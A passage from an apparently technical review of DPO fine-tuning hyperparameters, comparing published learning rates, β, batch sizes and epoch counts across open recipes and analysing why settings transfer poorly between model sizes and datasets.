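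| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B Think, 2025 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | – | 5 | 128 | – | Length-normalised |
| *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* | Pythia-2.8B, 2025 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | AdamW, linear, 5% warm-up | 0.1 | 32 | 2 | Standard |
| *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* | Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | AdamW | 0.1 | 256 | 2 | Standard |
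| *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* | Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | AdamW | 0.1 | 512 | 2 | Standard |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | Olmo Hybrid 7B, 2026 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 5 | – | 1 | Length-normalised |
| *WildTrace* | Olmo 3 7B, 2026 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Linear, 10% warm-up | 5 | 32 | 1 | – |

The β of 5 in the newer rows looks fifty times larger than the usual 0.1, but it belongs to a different loss. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, |y|:

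$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

If both responses have 50 tokens, β = 5 here is the same as β = 0.1 in the standard loss. If both have 200 tokens, it is the same as β = 0.025.

A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is common partly because people copied it, so the rows agree more than independent experiments would. *OLMo* took its DPO settings from Tülu 2, and the rate and β in *Olmo Hybrid* and *WildTrace* match those of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Pan and colleagues also used the Tülu 2 values for rate, β and batch size, though with cosine decay and two epochs.

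The three Olmo 3 rows are more informative because Ettinger and colleagues swept the learning rate together with the amount of data. Past an optimum, more preference training made the model worse. The Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, ended up with almost the same rate at 7B and 32B. The 7B Instruct model's rate is more than twelve times that of the 7B Think model. These two models start from different SFT checkpoints and train on different pairs, so the sweep doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, but it shows that parameter count alone is a poor guide to the rate.

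### Why DPO rates are so far below SFT rates

Tülu 2 used a learning rate 40 times lower for DPO than for SFT (20 times lower for the 70B model). The rate was 25 times lower for Olmo Hybrid and 80 times lower in *WildTrace*. It was only 4 times lower for the first OLMo, because that model's SFT rate was already low. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), which compares DPO with related methods, used 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and searched rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for the preference stage. For runs that started from a base model, and so also had to replace SFT, it searched between 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

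Few sources say why the DPO rate should be lower than the SFT rate. Two papers report problems with higher rates but don't explain them. *FIPO* (2024), which trained 13B and 70B models to rewrite prompts, used the same settings for SFT and preference training except for the rate, which it cut from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ because large rates made DPO collapse. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) warns that a rate too close to the SFT rate leads to repetitive output, though its runs used IPO and KTO, two relatives of DPO. Thinking Machines' customer guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, recommends a rate below that of SFT, typically 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, but gives no reason. *Tulu 3* justifies the lower rate for its 70B model by noting that larger models customarily get lower rates in SFT.

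The optimiser and the loss may explain this. With Adam, each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The Tülu 3 8B run made about 2,120 updates, using 271,409 pairs in batches of 128. Its learning rate climbed to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then fell linearly to zero, averaging half the peak. Even if every update pushed a weight the same way, it could not move by much more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ over the whole run. That is about 5% of a typical weight in a model of this size, which is of the order of 10⁻². At 2 × 10⁻⁵, an ordinary rate for SFT, the limit would be 0.02, as large as the weights themselves.

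SFT works with much higher ceilings than that. Mahadik and colleagues ran about 30,000 SFT updates with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a ceiling of about 0.46, and got working models. Successive updates partly cancel, so the actual movement was far smaller. More importantly, the SFT loss is low only if the model gives high probability to real text, so training corrects a model that starts producing nonsense.

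DPO has a much weaker safeguard of this kind. A run can keep lowering the loss by making the rejected response less likely. The probability taken from that response need not go to the chosen one, as likelihood displacement shows, and nothing in the loss steers it towards fluent text. A pair's weight also shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, the margin has to reach about 29 before the weight falls to 0.05. A low learning rate keeps the model close to a working SFT model even when the loss does not.

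By the same arithmetic, the two high rates in the table look less extreme. The Qwen3-1.7B run's rate is 100 times the Pythia run's, but its batch is 16 times larger, so it makes one sixteenth as many updates on the same data. If the schedules have the same shape, the limit on how far it can move the weights is about six times higher than Pythia's. For Llama 3 8B, the limit is 2.5 times Pythia's. A learning rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a run can move the weights without the number of updates.

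### When the rate is too low

When the learning rate is too low, training looks stable but barely changes the model. The loss stays near its starting value of 0.693, the margin and KL divergence stay near zero, and benchmark scores match the SFT model's. Kruzhilov's AdamW runs with extremely small β showed this pattern.

Length normalisation doesn't make the loss a better guide. If β = 5 and the log-ratios of two 200-token responses have come to differ by 0.01 per token, the loss is 0.668, barely below its starting value of 0.693. But the difference over the whole response is 2, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen more than sevenfold. With this loss, Δ is the logged margin divided by β and multiplied by the response length.

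Rounding can also prevent a policy from changing. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in training, a weight near 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 5 × 10⁻⁷ has no effect. Trainers normally avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimiser to update, but a memory-saving setup without that copy can leave most weights unchanged.

An ablation in *Tulu 3* may show the lower end of the useful range. On one mix of preference data, the 70B model had average benchmark scores of 71.06, 71.12 and 71.17 at rates of 1, 1.5 and 2 × 10⁻⁷, then 72.74 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The first three scores are nearly the same, as one would expect if training at those rates barely changed the model. Without the SFT model's score for comparison, though, we can't rule out that training changed the model but didn't improve its scores.

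### When the rate is too high

The mildest symptom of too high a rate is a drop in benchmark scores. Before choosing a recipe for Tülu 3, its developers ran a small search on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. DPO with the unchanged Tülu 2 recipe lowered the score to 55.2.

With the length-normalised loss, β = 5 and three epochs, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave 53.4 and a rate of 10⁻⁷ gave 56.1. One epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave 57.3, the best score in the search. As the product of rate and epochs increases, the score rises from 55.7 without DPO to 56.1 and 57.3, then falls to 53.4. These are only three runs, but they fit the idea that the score depends on how far training moves the model in total, and that training can move it too far.

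The 70B ablation shows how much the limit depends on the data. On the first mix, 5 × 10⁻⁷ beat 2 × 10⁻⁷ by 1.6 points. On the final mix, 2 × 10⁻⁷ won, with 74.35 against 71.14. Had the developers tuned the rate on the first mix and kept it, they would have lost more than three points on the second. (The text says that they also raised the batch size for the 70B model, but the final settings list 128 for both sizes.)

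At worst, the model stops producing usable text. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training could steer a model towards values that people hold but chatbots seldom express. It used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional to secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). In the self-expression setting, a 70B model trained using DPO with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.05 responded with counting sequences or repetition. That learning rate is a hundred times the one used for Tülu 3 70B.

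Zhang and colleagues responded by raising β to 0.2. If they used a version of Adam, this hardly changed the early updates, but it made pairs lose their influence sooner. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of about 15 when β is 0.2, compared with about 59 when β is 0.05.

The hyperparameter search for Tülu 3 suggests that a larger β reduces the harm from too high a learning rate, but that the rate remains a poor choice. With a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three epochs, raising β from 2 to 5, 10 and 15 lifted the average score from 46.8 to 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7. The score of 55.7 only matches that of the SFT checkpoint, whereas a lower rate or a shorter run produced a higher score than the checkpoint's.

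It is unclear why only the self-expression setting collapsed. Its preference pairs may have contained little useful signal. All 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues surveyed already leaned towards self-expression, and most sets of four sampled responses contained none that favoured survival values. Pairs drawn from such sets would differ mainly in accidental ways, and training would amplify those differences. This explanation is a guess, but the highest safe learning rate also depended on the data in the next case.

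### A search that had to go lower

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared two ways of making preference pairs. The original dataset, built for OLMo 2 1B, contains responses from many models, labelled by an LLM judge. The other method, delta learning, used the same prompts but took responses from a fixed pair of models and always treated the larger model's response as chosen. They trained chat models from 2024 or earlier, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 1,000 updates with a batch size of 128 and the length-normalised loss.

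Curci and colleagues first tried learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ on both kinds of data. On the regenerated pairs, 10⁻⁶ often degraded the model substantially, and 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tried, was frequently the best. Some runs at higher rates left the model worse than its SFT baseline. Because the best rate might have been below 10⁻⁷, they extended the search down to 10⁻⁸ for these pairs. They interpret this sensitivity to the learning rate as a sign that pairs from only two models change how training proceeds.

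A fixed rate would have made the comparison unfair, since a rate that suits one dataset can ruin a model trained on the other. Extending the grid of rates only partly solves this, because the initial experiments and some later ones still used the original grid. Some of the disadvantage of two-model pairs in those experiments may come from rates that were too high for them.

A very low optimal learning rate can also be a sign of bad preference data. If the pairs teach the wrong things, the best rate is the one that changes the model least. So if the lowest rate in a search keeps scoring best, and its score is about the same as the SFT model's, the problem is more likely to be the pairs than the learning rate.

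### LoRA and full fine-tuning

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports learning-rate searches for LoRA and full fine-tuning, both starting from the same 7B Mistral SFT model. With LoRA, the best of five DPO rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ was 10⁻⁴. With full fine-tuning, the best of five between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ was 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower. Both searches used β = 0.01 and one epoch, and neither best rate was at the edge of the range tested. The comparison was not controlled, because the full fine-tuning runs used SelectiveDPO, a variant that leaves out the most difficult pairs, and a batch size of 128 rather than the 64 used with LoRA. Those differences could hardly account for a factor of 100, but they make the exact figure unreliable.

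Other LoRA recipes also use higher learning rates for DPO than full training does. *RedditESS* (2025), a project on mental-health support, trained LoRA adapters with DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁵, β = 0.1 and a batch size of 4, after SFT at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The gap between LoRA and full training seems to be smaller in SFT. *Camels in a Changing Climate* used 10⁻⁴ for QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on a compressed copy of the model, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full training.

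Part of the reason is how LoRA builds its update. Usually, one of its two thin matrices starts at zero and the other at small random values, about 0.009 in size for a layer 4,096 wide. The first Adam update moves each entry of the zero matrix by about the learning rate η. At rank 16, each entry of the two matrices' product is then a sum of 16 terms of size 0.009η with mixed signs, or roughly 0.036η. In full fine-tuning, the same update would move the weight by about η, which is 28 times as much. The exact ratio depends on the rank and on a scaling factor that the developer sets, and it changes as the matrix that started at zero grows. This therefore accounts for a gap of one or two orders of magnitude but doesn't give a rule for converting between the two learning rates.

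LoRA doesn't always need a high rate. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs, adapters trained at 5 × 10⁻⁷ still learned normally, though over six epochs. Using a LoRA rate for full fine-tuning is riskier than the reverse. A rate of 10⁻⁴ would be 200 times the rate for Tülu 3 8B and five times the rate at which the 70B model began to count.

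## How much do batch size and training length matter?

Batch size and training length together determine the number of updates, which limits how far a run can move the weights at a given learning rate. Much of the apparent effect of batch size or extra epochs may come from this limit.

### From devices to updates

The global batch size is the number of pairs per device times the number of accumulation steps times the number of devices, so a configuration file that gives a batch of 128 on eight GPUs gives 32 on two, usually without any warning. On two GPUs, one pass over 60,000 pairs, about the size of the usual UltraFeedback training set, then takes 1,875 updates instead of 469.

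With a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a short warm-up and a linear decay to zero, cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 over the same data raises the furthest a weight can move from about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. The actual movement grows by less than a factor of four, because gradients from smaller batches are noisier and successive steps cancel more. A warm-up of 150 steps also takes up less of the run, falling from 32% at batch size 128 to 8% at 32.

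Published batch sizes can be hard to interpret. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, list a global batch of 4, eight accumulation steps and four GPUs. Eight accumulation steps on four GPUs need at least 32 pairs per update, which is inconsistent with a global batch of 4. The batch is 128 if 4 is the number of pairs per GPU at each accumulation step, or 32 if it is the total across all four GPUs. Three epochs of 60,000 pairs would take about 1,400 updates with a batch of 128 and 5,600 with a batch of 32.

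Even when a paper clearly states its batch size, fewer pairs may contribute to training. Khorasani and colleagues use a batch of 128, but a pair with an overlong response stays in the batch and contributes nothing to the gradient. They also drop the incomplete batch at the end of each pass, so one pass over the 6,766 pairs of HelpSteer2, a smaller relative of HelpSteer3, is 52 updates, with 110 pairs left over.

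### The gradient noise scale

A batch's gradient is an estimate of the average gradient over all the data, and larger batches give better estimates. How much better depends on how strongly the examples disagree. Write G for the average gradient and Σ for the covariance of the gradients of single examples. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, summarise the disagreement in one number, the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

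$$B_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^{2}}.$$

The numerator of B_noise is the total variance of single-example gradients, and the denominator is the squared length of the average gradient. A gradient estimated from a batch of B examples has variance Σ/B, so at B = B_noise its total variance equals the squared length of the average gradient.

From a quadratic approximation to the loss, McCandlish and colleagues derive the best step size ε for a given batch:

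$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}(B)=\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}.$$

The largest expected fall in the loss from one update follows the same formula. If the noise scale is 128, an update with a batch of 32 achieves 20% of the fall that a noiseless gradient would give, a batch of 128 achieves 50%, and a batch of 512 achieves 80%. Four updates with a batch of 32 use as many pairs as one update with a batch of 128, but can achieve up to 80% instead of 50%. Smaller batches therefore make better use of each example, but training with larger batches takes fewer updates and can finish sooner if there is enough hardware.

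McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image classification, language modelling, Atari games and Dota, among other tasks. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude, and it rose during training as the loss fell. The derivation assumes that examples are independent and that the batch is much smaller than the dataset. A batch of 128 is about 2% of HelpSteer2, so the second assumption holds for ordinary DPO runs.

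A bigger problem for DPO is that the theory concerns how fast the loss falls, and a lower DPO loss doesn't reliably mean a better model. So although the noise scale can show when a larger batch wastes compute, it can't show which batch size gives the best chat model.

### Changing the learning rate with the batch

One rule of thumb for plain SGD is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, because one update at batch 128 can replace four at batch 32 if its step is four times as large. This linear rule also follows from the formula for the best step size, which is approximately ε_max · B/B_noise when the batch size B is far below the noise scale B_noise.

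Adam's division by the typical size of recent gradients changes the calculation. When noise dominates, that typical size shrinks as 1/√B, so the useful part of each step already grows as √B. Going from 32 to 128 doubles the useful part of a step but leaves a quarter as many steps. Doubling the learning rate makes up the difference, which gives the square-root rule. For a recipe that works at batch 128 with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rules give:

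| Batch size | Updates per pass, 60,000 pairs | Linear rule | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,875 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 128 | 469 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 512 | 117 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both rules assume that the gradient changes little over the small steps that one large step replaces. For AdamW, the square-root rule is the better first guess as long as gradient noise dominates. When the batch is well above the noise scale, Adam's steps hardly depend on batch size, so keeping the total movement constant would again require scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size, which may make training unstable.

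The experiments by McCandlish and colleagues predate DPO by five years, so they don't directly support either rule here. Published DPO recipes don't follow the rules. Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 8B used the same learning rate with batches of 32 and 128, and *WildTrace* kept the rate from Olmo 3 7B Instruct while using a quarter of its batch. These recipes also differ in loss, data or training length, so they show only that developers have managed without rescaling the learning rate. A proper test would tune the learning rate separately at each batch size and compare the best results.

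### Fewer pairs drive each update

As DPO training goes on, fewer of the pairs in a batch contribute much to the gradient. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5. Suppose that later, 115 pairs in a batch of 128 have a weight of 0.05, because the policy already separates them well, and the other 13 have a weight of 0.8. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 30, so the gradient is about as noisy as one from 30 equally weighted pairs.

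Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, plotted the gradient weight during DPO training of a 66-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1. It fell almost to zero within the first third of the run and stayed there. (The formula printed beside the plot has the sign inside σ reversed and would give a rising curve.) They then split the data into thirds and replaced the reference model with the current policy before each new third, which reset every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5.

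Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary DPO learns little from the later data because its gradients are so small. But they used Adam, which largely cancels a uniform fall in gradient size. With their settings, Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 20 updates, so it adjusts quickly. The steps therefore stay much larger than one would expect from the raw gradients, but fewer and fewer pairs determine their direction.

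The policy orders many of those remaining pairs wrongly. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse a batch in which a fraction p of pairs have a scaled margin βΔ of −m or lower and the rest have one of m or higher. If the margins of both groups are equally sensitive to the parameters, the wrongly ordered pairs contribute at least p/(1 − p) · e²ᵐ times as much squared gradient as the others. With p = 10% and m = 2, this minimum is about six times.

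To see whether this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for three epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of pairs labelled for safety. During training, the top 30% of pairs in each batch contributed a growing share of the squared gradient, while the margin and accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell.

Some pairs that the policy orders wrongly are hard but correctly labelled, and so worth learning from, while others have bad labels. Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, weakens the updates from a few pairs with strongly negative margins once 30% of the run has passed. On Llama-3.2-3B it did this to 1,469 pairs, and a separate reward model also scored the rejected response higher in 1,328 of them (90%). The reward model may share some of the policy's errors, but this level of agreement suggests that long runs increasingly fit doubtful labels.

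### A test of batch size

Liu and colleagues also varied the batch size, training Llama-3.2-3B on the same safety data. They used two classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, to measure how often the trained models gave unsafe responses to attack prompts. Ordinary DPO tended to get worse as the batch size grew, while CompassDPO did better than DPO at every size tested.

Their tentative explanation is that larger batches are more likely to mix pairs with different margins and losses, so a few high-loss pairs can distort the update. This explanation is incomplete. A large batch is more likely to contain a high-loss pair, but the batch gradient is an average, so each pair also has a smaller share of the update. With random sampling, the proportion of high-loss pairs is the same on average in large and small batches.

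A simpler explanation is that larger batches allow fewer updates. The paper gives one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and one epoch for its DPO runs, and it mentions no retuning for different batch sizes. With 26,874 training pairs, a batch of 32 would allow 840 updates and a batch of 128 only 210. In the main experiment, DPO reduced the share of responses that MD-Judge rated unsafe from 66.8% to 11.3%. A run with fewer updates should land somewhere between those figures, so it would look worse.

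CompassDPO's results count against this explanation, because it made equally few updates at large batch sizes and did not get worse in the same way. It may have been better able to tolerate fewer updates, since its unsafe rate in the main experiment was only 1.6%. It also estimates its corrections from batch statistics, which become more reliable as the batch grows. Holding the number of updates fixed, or retuning the learning rate at each batch size, would help separate the two explanations. Without such a test, the result is a reason to avoid enlarging the batch while changing nothing else, but it doesn't show that small batches are better for DPO.

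### One pass or several

Early open recipes, such as those for Tülu 2 and the first OLMo, used three epochs, but the Allen Institute moved to one with Tülu 3. A small search for Tülu 3 supports the change: one epoch improved the SFT checkpoint, while three epochs with the same settings made it worse. Some researchers still train for three epochs. Kim and colleagues did so in their 2025 experiments, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.1.

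The staged run by Chen and colleagues shows roughly how quickly performance improves. Each stage trained on 10,000 new pairs, and the table shows the scores after each stage. AlignBench is a Chinese chat benchmark scored out of ten.

| Pairs used so far | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlignBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 15.4% | 6.99 | 6.08 |
| 10,000 | 26.0% | 21.6% | 7.60 | 6.23 |
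| 20,000 | 28.5% | 21.5% | 7.38 | 6.42 |
| 30,000 | 26.9% | 22.3% | 7.54 | 6.40 |

The first 10,000 pairs brought most of the improvement on every benchmark except AlignBench. The later stages added little, even though each began with all weights reset to 0.5, so small weights can't be the main reason later data helped less. The advantage over ordinary DPO is harder to judge. The paper compares the final stage with a run on all 30,000 pairs, which scored 25.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but another table gives the same four scores for a run on 10,000 pairs.

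Replacing the reference model also means that training no longer keeps the policy close to the original one, so the policy can move far from it over repeated rounds. Kim and colleagues replaced the reference model between two rounds of DPO on an 8B model. After the second round, the model's score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, had fallen from 76.2% to 68.6%, and its score on GSM8K, which tests mathematics, from 80.8% to 77.0%. The second round also used newly generated chosen responses, so the longer training may not be the only cause.

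Half a pass through the preference data can be enough for a clear gain. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 for 150 updates, which is 19,200 pairs, or about half the dataset. A reward model scored the responses of the model trained with ordinary DPO above those of the starting model in 59.4% of comparisons. Longer training might have done better or worse.

Comparing one-epoch and three-epoch training requires separate runs, because their learning-rate schedules differ. With a 10% warm-up and linear decay, the learning rate of a three-epoch run is still at 74% of its peak when the first epoch ends. Its learning rates summed over that epoch are about 1.5 times the sum for a complete one-epoch run with the same peak, so a bad checkpoint there doesn't show that one epoch is too long.

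The amount of training in one epoch also depends on the dataset. One epoch was about 2,120 updates for Tülu 3 8B, but would be 52 on HelpSteer2 with the same batch size. A second pass over such a small dataset may help simply because one pass makes too few updates. Khorasani and colleagues trained the pilot policies of their 8B model for 84 updates, or two passes over four fifths of HelpSteer2, and those of their 1B model for 150 updates, or about three and a half passes.

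Extra updates are more likely to cause overfitting when they repeat old pairs than when they use new ones. Almost every prompt in HelpSteer2 has only one pair, so a second pass repeats the same comparisons and adds no information about what people prefer. It can still widen the margins on those pairs, which lowers the training loss. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a better guide to overfitting, though it can't replace checking the model's own responses. If a small dataset needs more updates, a smaller batch provides them without repeating any pairs, but it makes the gradients noisier.

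## Do settings carry over to another model or dataset, and how should they be chosen?

Developers often reuse DPO settings that worked for another model, because a proper search takes many training runs. Mahadik and colleagues measured how much this can hurt performance by training Qwen3 models of five sizes (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) on the same grid of settings. The best learning rate and β depended on the model's size, the preference data and the benchmarks used to compare the results.

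### The grid and the score

Mahadik and colleagues trained every model with the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added settings where the best values seemed to lie outside this grid, bringing the total per model to between 10 (at 0.6B and 1.7B) and 18 (at 4B). Each run made one pass, or about 2,030 updates, over Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Allen Institute, using the standard DPO loss, AdamW and a batch size of 128. The project took 11,849 GPU-hours, including extra runs on Llama models and on a second dataset, and 29% of that time went to evaluation.

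The eleven benchmarks use different scales. To combine them, Mahadik and colleagues take each benchmark in turn, subtract the average score over all settings at that model size, and divide by the standard deviation. A setting's aggregate score Z is the mean of these standardised scores, either over the four chat benchmarks (those with an LLM judge), over the seven fixed tests or over all eleven. The *normalised regret* of setting i then says how far it falls short of the best setting in the set C under comparison:

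$$\mathrm{Regret}_i=\frac{\max_{j\in C}Z_j-Z_i}{\max_{j\in C}Z_j-\min_{j\in C}Z_j}.$$

If the best setting has a Z of 1.2 and the worst has −1.3, a setting with a Z of 0.2 has a regret of 0.4. The best setting always has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. If the scores are spread evenly, picking a setting at random gives an average regret of about 0.5.

Regret is a relative measure, so a regret of 1 is harmless if all the settings perform about equally well. At 4B, however, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would have an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison with the worst. The best setting scored 176 points above the SFT checkpoint, so the worst was about 120 points below that checkpoint and would lose to it in roughly two comparisons out of three.

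### From one model size to another

The table gives the best learning rate and β at each size. A dagger marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested.

| Model | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on fixed tests | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ †, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ †, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ †, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ †, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
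| Qwen3-8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ †, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ †, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ †, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate at 4B and above is 20 times lower than at 0.6B. The optimum at 4B and 8B could be even lower, because 4 × 10⁻⁷ was the lowest rate tried at those sizes. A β of 0.01 often performed best, but it was also the lowest value in the grid, so the best β is probably 0.01 or lower.

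Mahadik and colleagues tested whether whole rankings carry over between model sizes by comparing the order of the nine shared settings, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On the chat benchmarks, the correlation was 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 among the three larger models. It was negative for every pairing of a smaller model with a larger one, ranging from −0.13 to −0.72. A developer who tuned on the 1.7B model to save money would therefore have tended to pick settings that are poor for the 4B model.

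With only nine settings, correlations weaker than about 0.7 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so they mean little on their own. Each setting was also trained only once, so it is unknown how much the rankings would change with another random seed. On all eleven benchmarks, the reversal between the groups remained, but the agreement among the larger models mostly disappeared (the correlation was 0.67 between 4B and 8B, and −0.02 between 8B and 14B).

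Within the shared grid, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best setting on all eleven benchmarks at both 0.6B and 1.7B. The same setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, almost the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8B, so regret did not consistently increase with the difference in model size.

The direction of the error may matter more, since on a run of this length a rate that is too low seems to do much less harm than one that is too high. The best rate for 4B in the shared grid was 2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling it gave the regret of 0.997, while halving it, to the best setting for 8B, gave 0.028. Mahadik and colleagues also report 0.251 for moving the best 14B setting to 4B, but they list the same best setting for 14B and 8B, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

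Moving settings to another model family is no safer. The rankings of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was −0.67 for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 for the two 8B models. For the three Llama models, the best learning rate on the chat benchmarks fell with size, from 4 to 2 to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Across all eleven benchmarks, it rose from 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁶ and stayed there. The chat results give some support outside Qwen3 to the idea that larger models need lower rates for chat quality, but three models from two Llama releases can't establish a rule. The Olmo 3 Think models, which used almost the same rate at 7B and 32B, are a counterexample to any simple rule.

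*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* provides a second set of searches, on models from 2023 and 2024. It tried six values of β with three or four learning rates for each model and task, again with a batch of 128 and one pass. These were the best settings for DPO:

| Model | Preference data | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit summaries | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
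| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |

The best learning rates for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B differ by more than a factor of three on the same data, although the models are nearly the same size. Each is at an edge of the range tested, so the real gap may be larger. The best β varies by more than a factor of thirty across the table. In the paper, quality depends on the ratio of learning rate to β in much the same way at 3B and 8B. But the best ratio is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, so it doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

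### From one dataset to another

Mahadik and colleagues reran the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. They then took the best setting for each dataset across all eleven benchmarks and checked its regret on the other dataset.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
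|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings for each dataset was the worst for the other. Mahadik and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the preference data, and the result is reason enough to search again before copying a recipe. But the cause may be the number of updates rather than the content of the pairs. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one pass took about 469 updates instead of about 2,030, and the same learning rate could not move the weights as far.

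The best 8B and 14B settings have nearly the same learning rate summed over the whole run on both datasets, 1.0 × 10⁻³ on Dolci and 0.94 × 10⁻³ on UltraFeedback. Matching the Dolci sum at the smaller sizes would take UltraFeedback rates of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ (4B) and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ (0.6B and 1.7B). Both are above the highest rate in the grid, which worked best at these sizes. In the Llama searches on UltraFeedback, the best rate was also the highest one tested, 10⁻⁶.

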